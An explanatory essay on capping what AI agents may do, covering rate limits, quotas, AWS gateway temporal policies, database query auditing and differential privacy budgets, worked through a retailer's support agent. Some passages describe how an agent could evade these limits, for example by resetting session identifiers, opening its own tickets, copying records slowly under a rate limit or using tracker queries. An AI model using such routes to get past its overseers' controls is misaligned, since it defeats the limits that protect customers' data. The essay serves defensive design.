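Any of the first three methods can count something other than actions. If a page of 100 records uses 100 credits, the bound becomes b + rt records, and the copying takes about 2.8 days at 10 records a minute, whatever the page size. The bucket must hold at least 100 credits, or a full page would never go through. To pace by distinct people instead, the software would deduct a credit only for a customer who isn't already on its list.

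### When an action counts

A quota counted in records is awkward to enforce because the software often doesn't know how many records a call will return until it has returned them. Updating the count only after each result is risky when an agent makes several calls in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example from AWS, which published Dogwood, a language for writing rules about what an agent has already done. Three requests to transfer $2,000 each arrive together under a total cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third.

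When the size of an action is unknown in advance, the system can reserve the maximum. *Agent libOS* does this before it sends a call to a tool or model, then replaces the reservation with the measured use afterwards. If the call definitely never started, the system releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used. An agent that requests a page of up to 100 records would therefore need at least 100 records left in its quota, even if the page turned out to contain three.

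Counting requests also has drawbacks. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* suggests that caps should usually count all attempts, including refused ones. One of its rules blocks a transfer if it would bring the total over the past 12 hours above $50,000. If refused attempts count toward that total, an agent that enters $5,000,000 instead of $5,000 will have that transfer refused, along with every other transfer for the next 12 hours. AWS's reference documentation, *Authoring temporal policies*, is less clear about whether refused requests count. It also includes a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last completed one. Two transfers sent at the same moment would presumably both get through, because neither would have been completed when the other was checked.

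### Why a rate limit never caps the total

A quota is a total allowed per period that resets when the next period starts, so it works like a fixed window with a long period. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a company gateway, a server that handles all of the company's calls to AI models. Each rule sets how many dollars a user may spend per month on one family of models. The gateway emails the user at 90% of the limit, and at 100% it blocks further calls and emails again. New rules take effect by default, because a limit left off by mistake does nothing and gives no warning.

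Monthly quotas have the same boundary problem on a larger scale, since a user or the user's agent can use the full allowance on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next. A rolling 30-day period would prevent this, though users would find it harder to plan around. Letting unused allowance carry over turns the quota into a token bucket with a very large capacity b, so after ten idle months an agent could use eleven months' allowance in an afternoon.

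Whoever writes the quota must also decide whose actions it covers. AWS points out that "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. For the retailer, a quota on each customer's record would stop the agent from repeatedly reading one person's details, but not from reading everyone's details once.

An agent that keeps working under a rate limit will eventually reach any total, because the bound b + rt grows with time t. Lowering r only delays this, and the retailer can't lower r below what the job requires. If the support agent handles tickets from 1,000 different customers a day, its limit must be at least that high, and at that rate it could copy all 40,000 records in 40 days. A grant that expires after time T allows at most b + rT, but this caps the total only if the agent can't renew the grant.

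The retailer could instead set the limit per ticket. A limit of one customer per ticket allows 1,000 customers on a day with 1,000 tickets and none on a day without tickets. This limit is a budget because it doesn't refill while the ticket is open. The agent can get around it only by opening its own tickets, which the retailer can forbid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that limits costs in a similar way. It tracks spending per task, agent and user, and ends a task that goes over budget.

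Even so, a rate limit determines how much damage an agent can do before somebody intervenes. If the security team reviews the logs once a week, an agent limited to 1,000 customers a day can expose the records of about 7,000 before the review. Without a limit, an agent making ten calls a second at 100 records a page could copy the whole customer base in 40 seconds. Narasimha recommends combining rate limits with capped budgets and circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs).

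### Protecting the server or limiting the agent

Many of the rate limits agents run into today exist to protect servers and control costs. AWS says the default quotas on AgentCore, its service for running agents, keep the service stable and available for all users, and it lets customers request increases to some of them. Microsoft says the rate limits on an AI gateway for Azure Databricks help manage capacity and costs. These capacity limits differ from authority limits, which set how much a particular agent may do for a particular purpose, whether or not the server could handle more.

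The two kinds of limit can have the same value for years, and nobody may notice the difference until something changes. If the retailer buys a database that is ten times as fast, a limit that protects the database should go up, but a limit on how many customers' records the agent may read should stay the same because the agent's job hasn't changed. Shajari similarly distinguishes authority from feasibility. A change in service capacity can affect which requests are feasible at the moment, but it need not affect what the agent is allowed to do.

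If the counting software fails, a capacity limit should usually let requests through, because refusing them all would cause the outage the limit is meant to prevent. An authority limit should refuse them, because otherwise anyone who can break the counter can remove the limit. An agent that finds a server busy should wait and try again. But an agent that has used up its authority to read customers' records should stop or ask for more, and should wait only if the limit refills.

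In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much otherwise acceptable work may run but doesn't authorize any of it, so an agent with 500 calls left still needs permission for each one.

### What Amazon's gateway can enforce

AWS's AgentCore includes a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, and in August 2026 the company added two kinds of limit to it. Its documentation describes them in enough detail to test against the support agent:

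| | Gateway rate limits | Temporal policies |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Requests, model tokens, open connections | Past actions, or an amount stated in them |
| Longest window | 1 minute | 24 hours |
| Whose count | A user, role, agent, tool or model | One session |
| Can the caller restart the count? | Not by opening a new session | Yes, by starting a new session |

The rate limits in AWS's *Rate limit metrics* are capacity limits: requests per second or minute, model tokens per minute, and connections open at once. When an administrator sets more than one, the gateway refuses a request that exceeds any of them. Token use can exceed its limit, because the gateway estimates the input beforehand and records the actual total only after the model responds. A brief overshoot does little harm to a server, but it would matter if the limit counted people's medical records.

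Administrators choose which requests count toward the same limit. In an example from AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute and no single user can make more than 20, which keeps one person from using up everyone's allowance. If an agent's token carries the user's identity, its calls count against that user's limit. An agent acting for 500 users this way, at 20 requests a minute each, could make 10,000 a minute unless another limit covers them together. If the agent obtains a token of its own, its calls don't count against the user's limit, and the administrator has to write a separate limit for the agent.

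According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the gateway lets a request through if the rate-limiting service is unavailable or if it can't identify the group the request belongs to. AWS therefore warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. An administrator can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, but the change may take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway. In 30 seconds, a caller making ten calls a second, each returning 100 customer records, could copy 30,000 records.

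Temporal policies come closer to authority limits. They are written in Dogwood, and the gateway checks them against a record of the current session. AWS gives examples of a sliding-window rule that allows three transfers in any five minutes and a rule that refuses a transfer if it would make the total for the past five minutes reach 3,000. The longest window is 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A caller can restart the count by supplying a new session identifier, and AWS says such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The count also restarts when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, because the service ends the active sessions. An agent that has nearly used up its allowance then starts again from zero under the new rule.

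For the retailer, much of this depends on who sets the identifier. If the ticketing software creates one for each ticket and the agent can't alter it, a count per session becomes a count per ticket and works as a small budget for up to 24 hours. If the agent's own code picks the identifier, the slow copying of the customer base can continue indefinitely.

Breadth is harder to limit than volume. InfoQ reports that Dogwood has an operator for counting distinct values, but AWS lists only counts and sums as the totals available for AgentCore's temporal policies. A retailer could limit breadth without counting by adapting AWS's example of a bank whose agent may transfer money from an account only if it has verified the caller's identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. A similar rule for reading records would restrict the agent to customers who had contacted the retailer. It wouldn't help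 when the agent has to search for a customer before it knows whose identity to verify.

Cedar, the older AWS language on which Dogwood builds, evaluates each request separately, so automated tools can analyse what a set of policies permits. InfoQ reports that these tools don't work on temporal conditions, which depend on past events, and that checking a request can take longer as the record of those events grows. AgentCore's temporal policies also can't enforce a limit across sessions, because each session has its own history. AWS gives the example of a bank that wants to allow each customer ten transfers a day, counted across all of that customer's sessions.

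## Inference control and query auditing in databases

Enforcing a limit across sessions requires a record of what each caller has already received. Database researchers began working on this problem in the 1970s, mostly for censuses and government files. They studied how permitted answers can together reveal something nobody was supposed to learn. A user might collect so many individually harmless records that the collection becomes sensitive, or combine two or three statistics about large groups to work out one person's salary.

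### The secret phone book

In *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey published by the US National Computer Security Center in 1996, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues give the traditional example of an intelligence agency that treats each entry in its phone book as unclassified but the whole book as secret. A caller who knows an employee's name can get her number from the operator, but nobody without clearance may have the book. The researchers call this cardinal aggregation, because the number of entries makes the data sensitive. The equivalent restriction on an agent would be a limit on breadth.

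Ashby also found that some army systems treated more than five records as secret and fewer as unclassified, according to Burns (1993) in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, the record of a 1991 workshop. A sum or average over more than five records was secret too. Researchers had proposed letting users without clearance run only prewritten queries, or capping each calculation at five records. Bill Maimone of Oracle suggested auditing these users and raising an alarm if they requested too many records.

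A cap on each query doesn't limit the total, since a user can collect the records five at a time. Ashby and colleagues make the same objection to database views, which show a predefined part of the data. An ordinary view keeps no record of what each user has already seen. Reviewing the logs afterwards catches some collectors but doesn't prevent the collection, and a patient user can stay below whatever rate looks suspicious.

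Some of the workshop's participants thought the army rule protected the wrong thing, because the secret was whatever somebody could infer from the records. Ashby and colleagues ask what the secret is in the phone book. It might be the size of the agency, the strength of each division, or the names of a few special employees. A caller could collect hundreds of numbers without learning the agency's size, but three might be enough to reveal who works in one small office.

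Their example of a communications network has a clearer rationale. An adversary who knows about one or two broken circuits can't do much, but one who knows about all of them may be able to find the single remaining link that holds the network together. The retailer would have to reason about its own limit in the same way. If it wants to protect customers' privacy, each additional record disclosed does about as much harm as the last, so the limit should stay close to what the job requires. If it wants to keep a competitor from getting the customer list, the first few hundred records hardly matter.

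According to the survey, some researchers considered such policies fundamentally unsound. The agencies adopted them anyway as a compromise, because they couldn't operate efficiently if every phone number were secret.

### Charging users for what they have received

Keeping count of everything a user has seen had looked impossibly difficult, according to Ashby and colleagues, until Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed an accounting method. Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, describe an improved version. An administrator defines a sensitive set of records and sets a threshold for it. The system keeps a separate account for each user and answers a query only if

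sensitive records already received + new ones in this answer ≤ threshold

A record counts toward the user's limit only the first time the user receives it. The system stores the user's history as descriptions such as "everyone in division A" instead of listing every record, so the history can stay short even when the answers were long.

The improvement deals with users who get sensitive records without asking for them directly. The paper's sample phone book has ten people in it. Suppose the sensitive set is the names of people who work in room 307 of building 1. The earlier version counted a query against the threshold only if it covered name, building and room together. A user could therefore ask for everyone in building 1 and get five names, without their rooms, and the query wouldn't count. The user could then ask who works in rooms 305 and 455 of the same building and get three names.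 That query wouldn't count either, because those rooms aren't sensitive. The two people left over, C. Jones and R. Helmick, must be in room 307.

In the improved version, each name from the sensitive set that a query returns counts toward the threshold, whether or not the query mentions rooms. The list for building 1 now counts as two, for Jones and Helmick, so with a threshold of one the system refuses it. Marks and colleagues argue that no combination of queries can get around a threshold enforced this way. The drawback is that some harmless requests now count heavily toward the threshold. If the organization has to publish the staff list for building 1, it can no longer protect room 307 separately and has to treat the whole building as sensitive.

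An agent could do the same subtraction on customer records. If the retailer lets it list at most five customers under investigation for fraud, the agent could identify more by fetching all the customers in a town and removing those returned by a second request for customers not under investigation. A counter that covers only requests for customers under investigation would stay at zero.

When an answer would exceed what remains of a user's allowance, the system refuses the whole query. Marks and colleagues consider returning as many records as the allowance permits, but point out that the answer would then be incomplete, and that somebody would have to decide whether to tell the user. An incomplete answer matters more when an agent acts on it. An agent looking for customers whom the shop charged twice might receive the first 20 of 300, refund those, and report the job finished.

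The method covers only a single table and simple conditions such as "room = 307". It also assumes that nobody adds or deletes records while the account is running, which is unrealistic for a retailer's customer database that changes all day.

### Totals that give away a salary

Census offices and similar bodies have a different problem, because they want to publish statistics without releasing anyone's record. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and someone who compares enough of them can infer information about an individual.

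The most obvious leak is a total that covers only one person. Designers therefore set a minimum query-set size, k, which is the fewest people a query may cover. They also need a maximum, because someone could otherwise subtract the total for everyone except one person from the total for everyone. In a database of n people, the system therefore answers only queries that cover between k and n − k people.

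Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 that these size limits hardly help. Their example is a made-up university college with 12 employees, five of them women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
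| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

With k = 2, the system answers queries that cover between 2 and 10 people. Somebody who knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor wants to find out her salary. The direct query covers one person, so the system refuses it. It does answer these two:

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
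| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

The counts differ by one, which confirms that Dodd is the only female computer science professor, and the totals differ by her salary. The description "women except computer science professors" is called a tracker. If the groups are too small for the system to answer, the questioner can add the same irrelevant people to both, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

A tracker of this kind has to fit one particular person. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database and requires no knowledge of anybody in it. It can be any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. Here that means 4 to 8 people, so the seven men will do. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

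total(C) = total(C or men) + total(C or women) − total(everyone)

Everyone in the college belongs to at least one of the first two groups on the right, and the members of C belong to both, so adding those groups' totals and subtracting the total for everyone leaves only the total for C. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The system blocks a direct query for the total for everyone, but it allows queries for the men's and women's totals, which add up to it.

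Raising the minimum group size harms honest users before it stops attackers. In a database of 40,000 customers, a minimum of 5,000 would rule out most useful queries, yet any group of 10,000 to 30,000 customers would still work as a general tracker. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is almost always easy to find.

A server would not detect the attack on Dodd's salary by counting any of the usual units, because the attack takes only two queries, which return a few numbers and open no individual record. A salary could also be disclosed by accident. If an agent reports the total payroll every week and one person joins between two reports, anyone who reads both can work out the newcomer's pay.

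### Limiting how far queries overlap

The first attack on Dodd's salary works because the two groups are nearly the same. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) studied what would happen if a system limited this overlap. They had noticed that even sophisticated access controls of the time kept no history of the information already given out.

In their model, every query returns the total for exactly k people, no two queries may share more than r people, and the user knows l of the values beforehand. They proved that finding out one more person's value takes at least

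1 + (k − l − 1) / r

queries. To isolate one person in a total, the user has to cancel out everyone else in it whose value is unknown. Each of those people must therefore appear in another query as well, and a further query can include at most r of them. With groups of 100 and an overlap of at most 10, the formula gives 10.9, so ten queries are always safe. If the user already knows 50 of the values, it gives 5.9, and only five are safe.

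Ten queries are not many for an analyst, and the overlap rule also forbids the most natural ones. Breaking a total down by age or sex means querying a group that lies entirely inside the first one. Even a query about a different group of the right size can be refused. An analyst who had asked about 100 customers in one town couldn't then ask about the 100 biggest spenders if 11 of them were in the first group.

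An overlap limit without a cap on the number of queries doesn't keep the data safe. Dobkin and colleagues show how to defeat even the strictest version, in which two queries may share at most one person. Suppose each query must cover 100 people. The user arranges 9,900 people in a grid of 99 rows and 100 columns and asks for the total of each row. Each column has only 99 people, so the user adds the same extra person to every column and asks for those totals too. The row totals and the column totals each cover everyone in the grid once, but the column totals also include the extra person 100 times. Subtracting the sum of the row totals from the sum of the column totals and dividing by 100 gives that person's value after 199 queries.

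Each of those 199 queries would look harmless on its own. Dobkin and colleagues take such schemes as evidence that it is hard to tell whether a series of simple queries can expose someone.

### Checking each query against every earlier answer

In query auditing, a system works out what the next answer would reveal when combined with all the earlier ones, instead of relying on a fixed rule about size or overlap. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes two forms. An offline auditor examines queries that the system has already answered to detect breaches. An online auditor examines each query as it arrives and refuses it if the answer would expose someone.

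For totals of ordinary numbers, the online auditor treats each answered query as an equation with one unknown for each person. It checks whether combining the new query's equation with the earlier ones would isolate a single unknown, and refuses the query if so. After answering the query about all women, it would refuse the one about women other than computer science professors, because the difference between the two totals is Dodd's value. It would still give separate totals for female professors and female students if there were more than one female student. This makes it much less restrictive than a rule limiting the overlap between queries.

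The calculation changes if the user knows what values are possible. Shmatikov gives three equations that show this. Suppose that w, x, y and z stand for four customers, each scored 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and that the system has released three totals:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

These equations would have many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, but they have only one when each unknown must be 0 or 1. The second and third equations together imply that x and y are equal. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both must be 0. Then w and z must be 1, and the user knows who missed a payment. An auditor that assumed the values could be any numbers would have allowed all three queries. Much of the data companies hold about customers is yes-or-no data like this.

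### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose that three customers owe the retailer x1, x2 and x3, in thousands of dollars. A user asks for the largest of the three debts, and the auditor allows the answer:

max(x1, x2, x3) = 9

That doesn't reveal who owes the 9. The user then asks for max(x1, x2), and the auditor looks up the true answer before deciding whether to release it. If the answer is 9, releasing it is safe, because the user learns only that at least one of the first two customers owes 9. If the answer is less than 9, releasing it would reveal that the third customer owes 9, so the auditor refuses.

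The auditor refuses only when the first two debts are both below 9. A user who knows this can infer from a refusal that x3 = 9, which is the value the refusal was meant to hide.

Shmatikov's slides give two more examples, credited to Nissim. In the first, the system has disclosed that three numbers add up to 15 and then refuses to give the largest. The largest would reveal an individual value only if all three were equal, so each must be 5. In the second, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would narrow a value down to within one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, which means both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50, so the second can't be close to 100. The user now knows that the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

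An auditor's refusal can leak information if it depends on data the user can't see. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes an auditor that decides whether to answer a new query from the query itself, the earlier queries and the answers already given, without using the new query's true answer. The auditor is called "simulatable" because the user has the same information and could work out the decision independently. A refusal therefore tells the user nothing new.

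In the example with three debts, a simulatable auditor checks every answer to max(x1, x2) that is consistent with the first answer. Because an answer of 8 would expose the third customer, the auditor refuses the query even when the true answer is 9 and would do no harm. If each customer is equally likely to have the largest debt, the original auditor refuses a third of the time and the simulatable one refuses every time. Two-thirds of the simulatable auditor's refusals therefore withhold a harmless answer, but without them a refusal would reveal that the third customer has the largest debt.

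How much this restricts users depends on what they ask. For totals of numbers with no known limits, it adds no restrictions, because whether the equations isolate someone depends on who is in each group, not on the amounts. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that auditing totals on a large database leads to few refusals. The restrictions are greater for maximums, minimums and yes-or-no data. For mixed types of query, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes instead working out what each refusal reveals and accounting for it in later audits.

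### Slow checks, outside knowledge and shared answers

An online auditor has to decide whether to allow each query while the user waits. The check is fast for totals of ordinary numbers. With yes-or-no data, the auditor has to rule out every other combination of values that would fit the answers, and with 40,000 customers there are 2 to the power of 40,000 combinations to start with. This problem is coNP-hard, and no known method is always fast. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* reports that existing methods also take too much time and storage when a breach is defined as narrowing a value down to a range.

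Shmatikov describes a shortcut for auditing queries on yes-or-no data. For each customer, the auditor looks for a partner who has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged, so no one can tell from the answers which of the two has which value. If every customer has a partner, the queries are safe. The shortcut sometimes refuses harmless queries, and because it uses the real values to find partners, its refusals may leak information about them. An auditor that checks an agent's calls at ten a second would probably need such shortcuts, and it would refuse more often as a result.

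Auditors also miss what the user has learned elsewhere. If a user already knows what Cook, Flynn, Irons and Knapp earn, a single query for the total for all women reveals Dodd's salary, though the query looks harmless to the auditor. Dobkin and colleagues allow for this with the number l, but somebody has to guess its value. Many researchers assumed that users know only what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues point out that real adversaries also use specialized knowledge and common sense. A language model has a great deal of both, and an agent may also have a web browser and the customer's emails.

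Two users can also divide the work. One asks for the total salary of all women, the other asks for the same total without computer science professors, and they compare the answers. Marks and colleagues leave this problem open, because their system gives each user a separate account. Pooling the accounts would stop it, but each user's queries would then leave fewer for the others. In a department of 12 people, an auditor can release at most 11 independent totals, because a twelfth would reveal every salary. With a pooled account, all users share those 11 for as long as the salaries stay the same. Agents make collusion easier because an operator can start a hundred copies of the same agent, which is one reason to use monitors that compare several runs.

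Even a perfect auditor of this kind only prevents someone from learning a value exactly or to within a set range. Good guesses are harder to prevent. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim published a reconstruction result showing how much an attacker can recover from many fairly accurate totals, and much of the field moved towards adding noise to the answers as a result.

### Agents that need the record itself

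Most of these methods treat the release of any individual's value as a failure. The retailer's support agent needs to see individual records to handle tickets, so even a minimum group size of two would block its work. The phone-book methods are relevant to this kind of work because they let users see individual records but limit how many.

Some agents need only statistics, such as one that writes a monthly report on refunds by region. The retailer could give that agent a tool that returns totals but no records, so that it could not copy the customer base. The main concern would then be trackers, which an agent might produce without bad intent. When one large customer distorts an average, a sensible analyst recalculates it without that customer. If the report gives both averages and the number of customers, a reader can work out how much that customer was refunded. Because the agent chooses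 its queries as it goes, nobody can check them for such pairs beforehand.

Hiding the sensitive fields of a record isn't always enough either. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* examines how hidden data can leak through its connections with data the user is allowed to see. If the retailer hides the amount of a refund but shows the customer's balance before and after it, the agent can calculate the refund by subtraction. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) extends simulatable auditing from statistics to tables of individual records, where refusing a query can be as unsafe as answering it.

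An agent can learn hidden information from a refusal. Suppose the retailer blocks the support agent only from the records of customers under investigation for fraud. When the system refuses to open a record, the agent learns that the customer is under investigation, and it may tell her that it can't open her file. The retailer could make refusals less revealing by having the system also refuse on grounds that don't depend on the hidden data. For instance, it could pass every tenth ticket to a person, along with all tickets from customers under investigation, so that a refusal could have either explanation. This gives weaker protection than a simulatable rule, because a refusal would still be evidence that the customer is under investigation.

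A simple limit on the number of customers doesn't have this problem. An agent that knows its limit is 20 and has opened 20 records can predict that the system will refuse the next new customer, so it learns nothing from the refusal. In that sense the limit is already simulatable. This is no longer true when the agent runs searches. The system that Marks and colleagues describe runs the query, counts the sensitive records in the result, and refuses if there are too many. If an agent has one record left in its allowance and asks for all customers named Sophia Silva who are under investigation, it can infer from a refusal that there are at least two.

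Reserving the maximum beforehand, as *Agent libOS* does, would also fix this, because the system then decides without looking at the result. But as with simulatable auditing, the system refuses some searches that would have stayed within the limit.

The query history also has to last as long as the information is useful to whoever holds it. A person who looked up 20 phone numbers last year may still have them, so a count that restarts every 24 hours can understate what that person knows. For an agent, how long the history should last depends on what happens to the records after the run. If they existed only in the model's working context and the retailer has deleted it, a new run starts without them, and a fresh count is reasonable. If the agent saved them to a file or emailed them, they still count, even if they are not in the new run's context.

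## Differential privacy budgets

In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that a user with enough fairly accurate totals can rebuild most of a database, even if none of the totals is exact. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, grew out of this finding. A system that uses it adds random noise to every answer and measures how much that answer could reveal about any one person. The system adds up these measurements and can stop answering before their sum exceeds a preset budget.

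### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

Suppose the retailer records whether each of its 40,000 customers has ever missed a payment. A user may ask how many customers in any group have missed one, and every answer is within 100 of the true count. The user then searches for a list of 40,000 yeses and noes that fits all the answers.

Any list that fits the system's answers must be nearly right. Suppose the list wrongly shows a group of customers as having missed a payment. The true count of missed payments in this group is zero, and the count according to the list is the size of the group. The system's answer is within 100 of both numbers, so the group has at most 200 members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly shows at most 200 customers as not having missed a payment. It is therefore wrong about at most 400 people, or 1% of the database.

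This attack requires an answer for every possible group, which is far more queries than anyone could make. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs a much more manageable number, provided the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of people. For 40,000 customers, the square root is 200. A system that answers many queries with errors well below 200 is at risk, so it has to give less accurate answers or fewer of them. A privacy budget links accuracy to the number of answers, because more accurate answers use up the budget faster.

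### What ε measures

Let M be the program that answers queries, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

Changing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. When ε is 0, privacy is perfect but the answers are useless, because they don't depend on the data.

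The number ε also limits how much an answer can change what a user believes about a record. If a user knows every other customer's record and thinks the last customer is equally likely to have missed a payment or not, an answer with ε = 0.1 can make the user at most 52.5% sure either way. The limit is 73% with ε = 1 and 99.995% with ε = 10. Unlike a query auditor's check, this guarantee holds even if the user knows everything except the one record.

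For a count, the standard method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) explain in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*:

answer = true count + Z, where Z has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

Changing one person's record changes the true count by at most 1. This shifts the probability density of the noisy answer by at most 1, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average and by more than 30 about one time in 20. The size of the noise doesn't depend on the true count, so an error that hardly matters for a count of 12,000 can make a count of 12 useless.

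The noise added to a total has to grow with the most that one person could contribute. In the college of 12 employees whose salaries leaked through the difference between two totals, the highest salary is $25,000, so protecting the salary totals at ε = 0.1 would require noise averaging $250,000. That much noise would prevent anyone from working out Dodd's $15,000 salary from two totals, but it would also leave little to learn about the women's $90,000 total.

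### How the losses add up

If the program answers two queries with separate noise, the probability of getting a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities. Changing one person's record changes each by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). For k queries the factor is e^(kε). The privacy losses add up, even if the user picks each query after seeing the previous answer. This is called basic composition. With ε = 0.1 per query, a budget of 1 allows ten queries.

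Adding the losses reflects a real danger, because a user who asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers reduces the average error from 10 to about 1. Basic composition puts the total loss for those queries at 10, a level at which the guarantee allows the user to become nearly certain about any one customer.

Basic composition is pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer reveals as much as it possibly could. In practice the noise makes some answers point towards the truth about a person and others away from it, and these partly cancel out. Advanced composition takes advantage of this. It gives a total of

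ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

where δ is, loosely, the probability that the loss exceeds the stated total. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are about 1.05 and 5.26, which makes 6.3 in place of 10.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

The advanced formula gives the lower total only from 35 queries onward. For 100 queries, an exact calculation gives an even lower total, just under 5. δ has to be very small, because the definition would allow a program that published each customer's full record with probability δ. With 40,000 customers, such a program would have a 4% chance of exposing at least one of them if δ were one in a million, and would expose about 40 if δ were one in a thousand.

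Some sets of queries use less of the privacy budget than the sum of what each query would use alone. For example, if an agent counts refunds in each of ten regions, and the customers' regions aren't secret, the ten counts together use only as much of the budget as one, because each customer affects only one count.

### Filters and odometers

The usual composition theorems apply only when the number of queries and the ε of each are fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues point out that analysts seldom work this way, and give the example of one who keeps asking questions until an answer passes some threshold. An agent looking for the cause of a rise in refunds would do much the same, and might want a rough count from one query and a precise count from another.

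"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" proposes two tools for tracking privacy loss across queries. A privacy filter enforces a preset budget by checking, before each query, whether the new ε would take the total over it. If so, the filter halts without answering. With a budget of 1, the agent could make six rough counts at ε = 0.1 and then use the remaining 0.4 for a more precise count, with an average error of 2.5. A privacy odometer has no preset limit. After every answer, it reports an upper bound on the loss so far.

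A filter suits a permission better than an odometer does. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that an odometer can't give a differential privacy guarantee in advance, partly because its final reading may depend on the data. An odometer can show a security team how much an agent has learned, but somebody still has to decide when to stop the agent.

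Like a simulatable auditor, the basic filter gives nothing away when it refuses, because it decides from the ε values alone.

Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the ε values works for both tools when the agent chooses them as it goes, but that putting those values into the advanced composition formula does not. The formula limits the loss after a fixed number of queries, but the actual loss drifts up and down, and an agent that can stop at any time might stop when the loss is unusually high. They designed a filter whose bound is nearly as tight as advanced composition's, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer's bound has to be slightly looser in some cases, because its reading must be right after every query.

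### When choosing as you go costs extra

More exact accounting would let an agent make more queries under the same budget, but it can fail when the agent chooses its queries as it goes. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Exact accounting describes each query by the losses it might cause and how likely each one is. Two queries can then be hard to rank, for example when one has a small chance of a large loss and the other has a large chance of a small loss.

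Suppose an agent runs query A and then chooses between A and B depending on the answer. Running A twice might fit the budget, and so might running A and then B. But by choosing A after some answers and B after others, the agent can combine the worst features of both sequences, and the overall privacy loss can exceed the budget. A filter that checks only the sequence the agent follows will miss this. The problem doesn't arise when each query's privacy loss is measured by a single number, as in basic composition, because the query with the larger number is then always the worse one.

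The paper also shows that, for a common class of queries, the true loss exceeds the intended one by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of queries. Regehr and colleagues also offer a better filter, which tracks the remaining budget instead of the amount spent. It uses Gaussian differential privacy, which measures loss by how hard it is to tell two overlapping bell curves apart. When each query is small compared with the budget, the new filter allows about 50% more queries on average than the older Gaussian filter. By their formulas, a budget of 1 in Gaussian units covers about 64 queries at ε = 0.1 with the older filter and about 100 with the new one. No method could allow more in the long run, even if the agent fixed all its queries in advance.

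Other researchers are trying to base each deduction from the privacy budget on what an answer actually revealed instead of the most it could have revealed. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) develops filters that do this, and *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) compares them with filters that use only the queries.

### What an agent's permission can borrow

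Most of an agent's permissions don't involve noisy statistics, but the design of a privacy budget is useful for them too because its unit measures harm directly. A privacy budget would measure the two queries that exposed Dodd's salary by how much they could reveal about her.

The total privacy loss from several queries is provably at most the sum of their ε values, so an administrator who allows ten queries knows their maximum combined loss. A cap on distinct customers works similarly but more simply. If one run opens 20 customers' records and another opens 30, together they open the records of at most 50 customers.

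The filter's refusal rule is worth copying too, since it checks the budget before releasing an answer.

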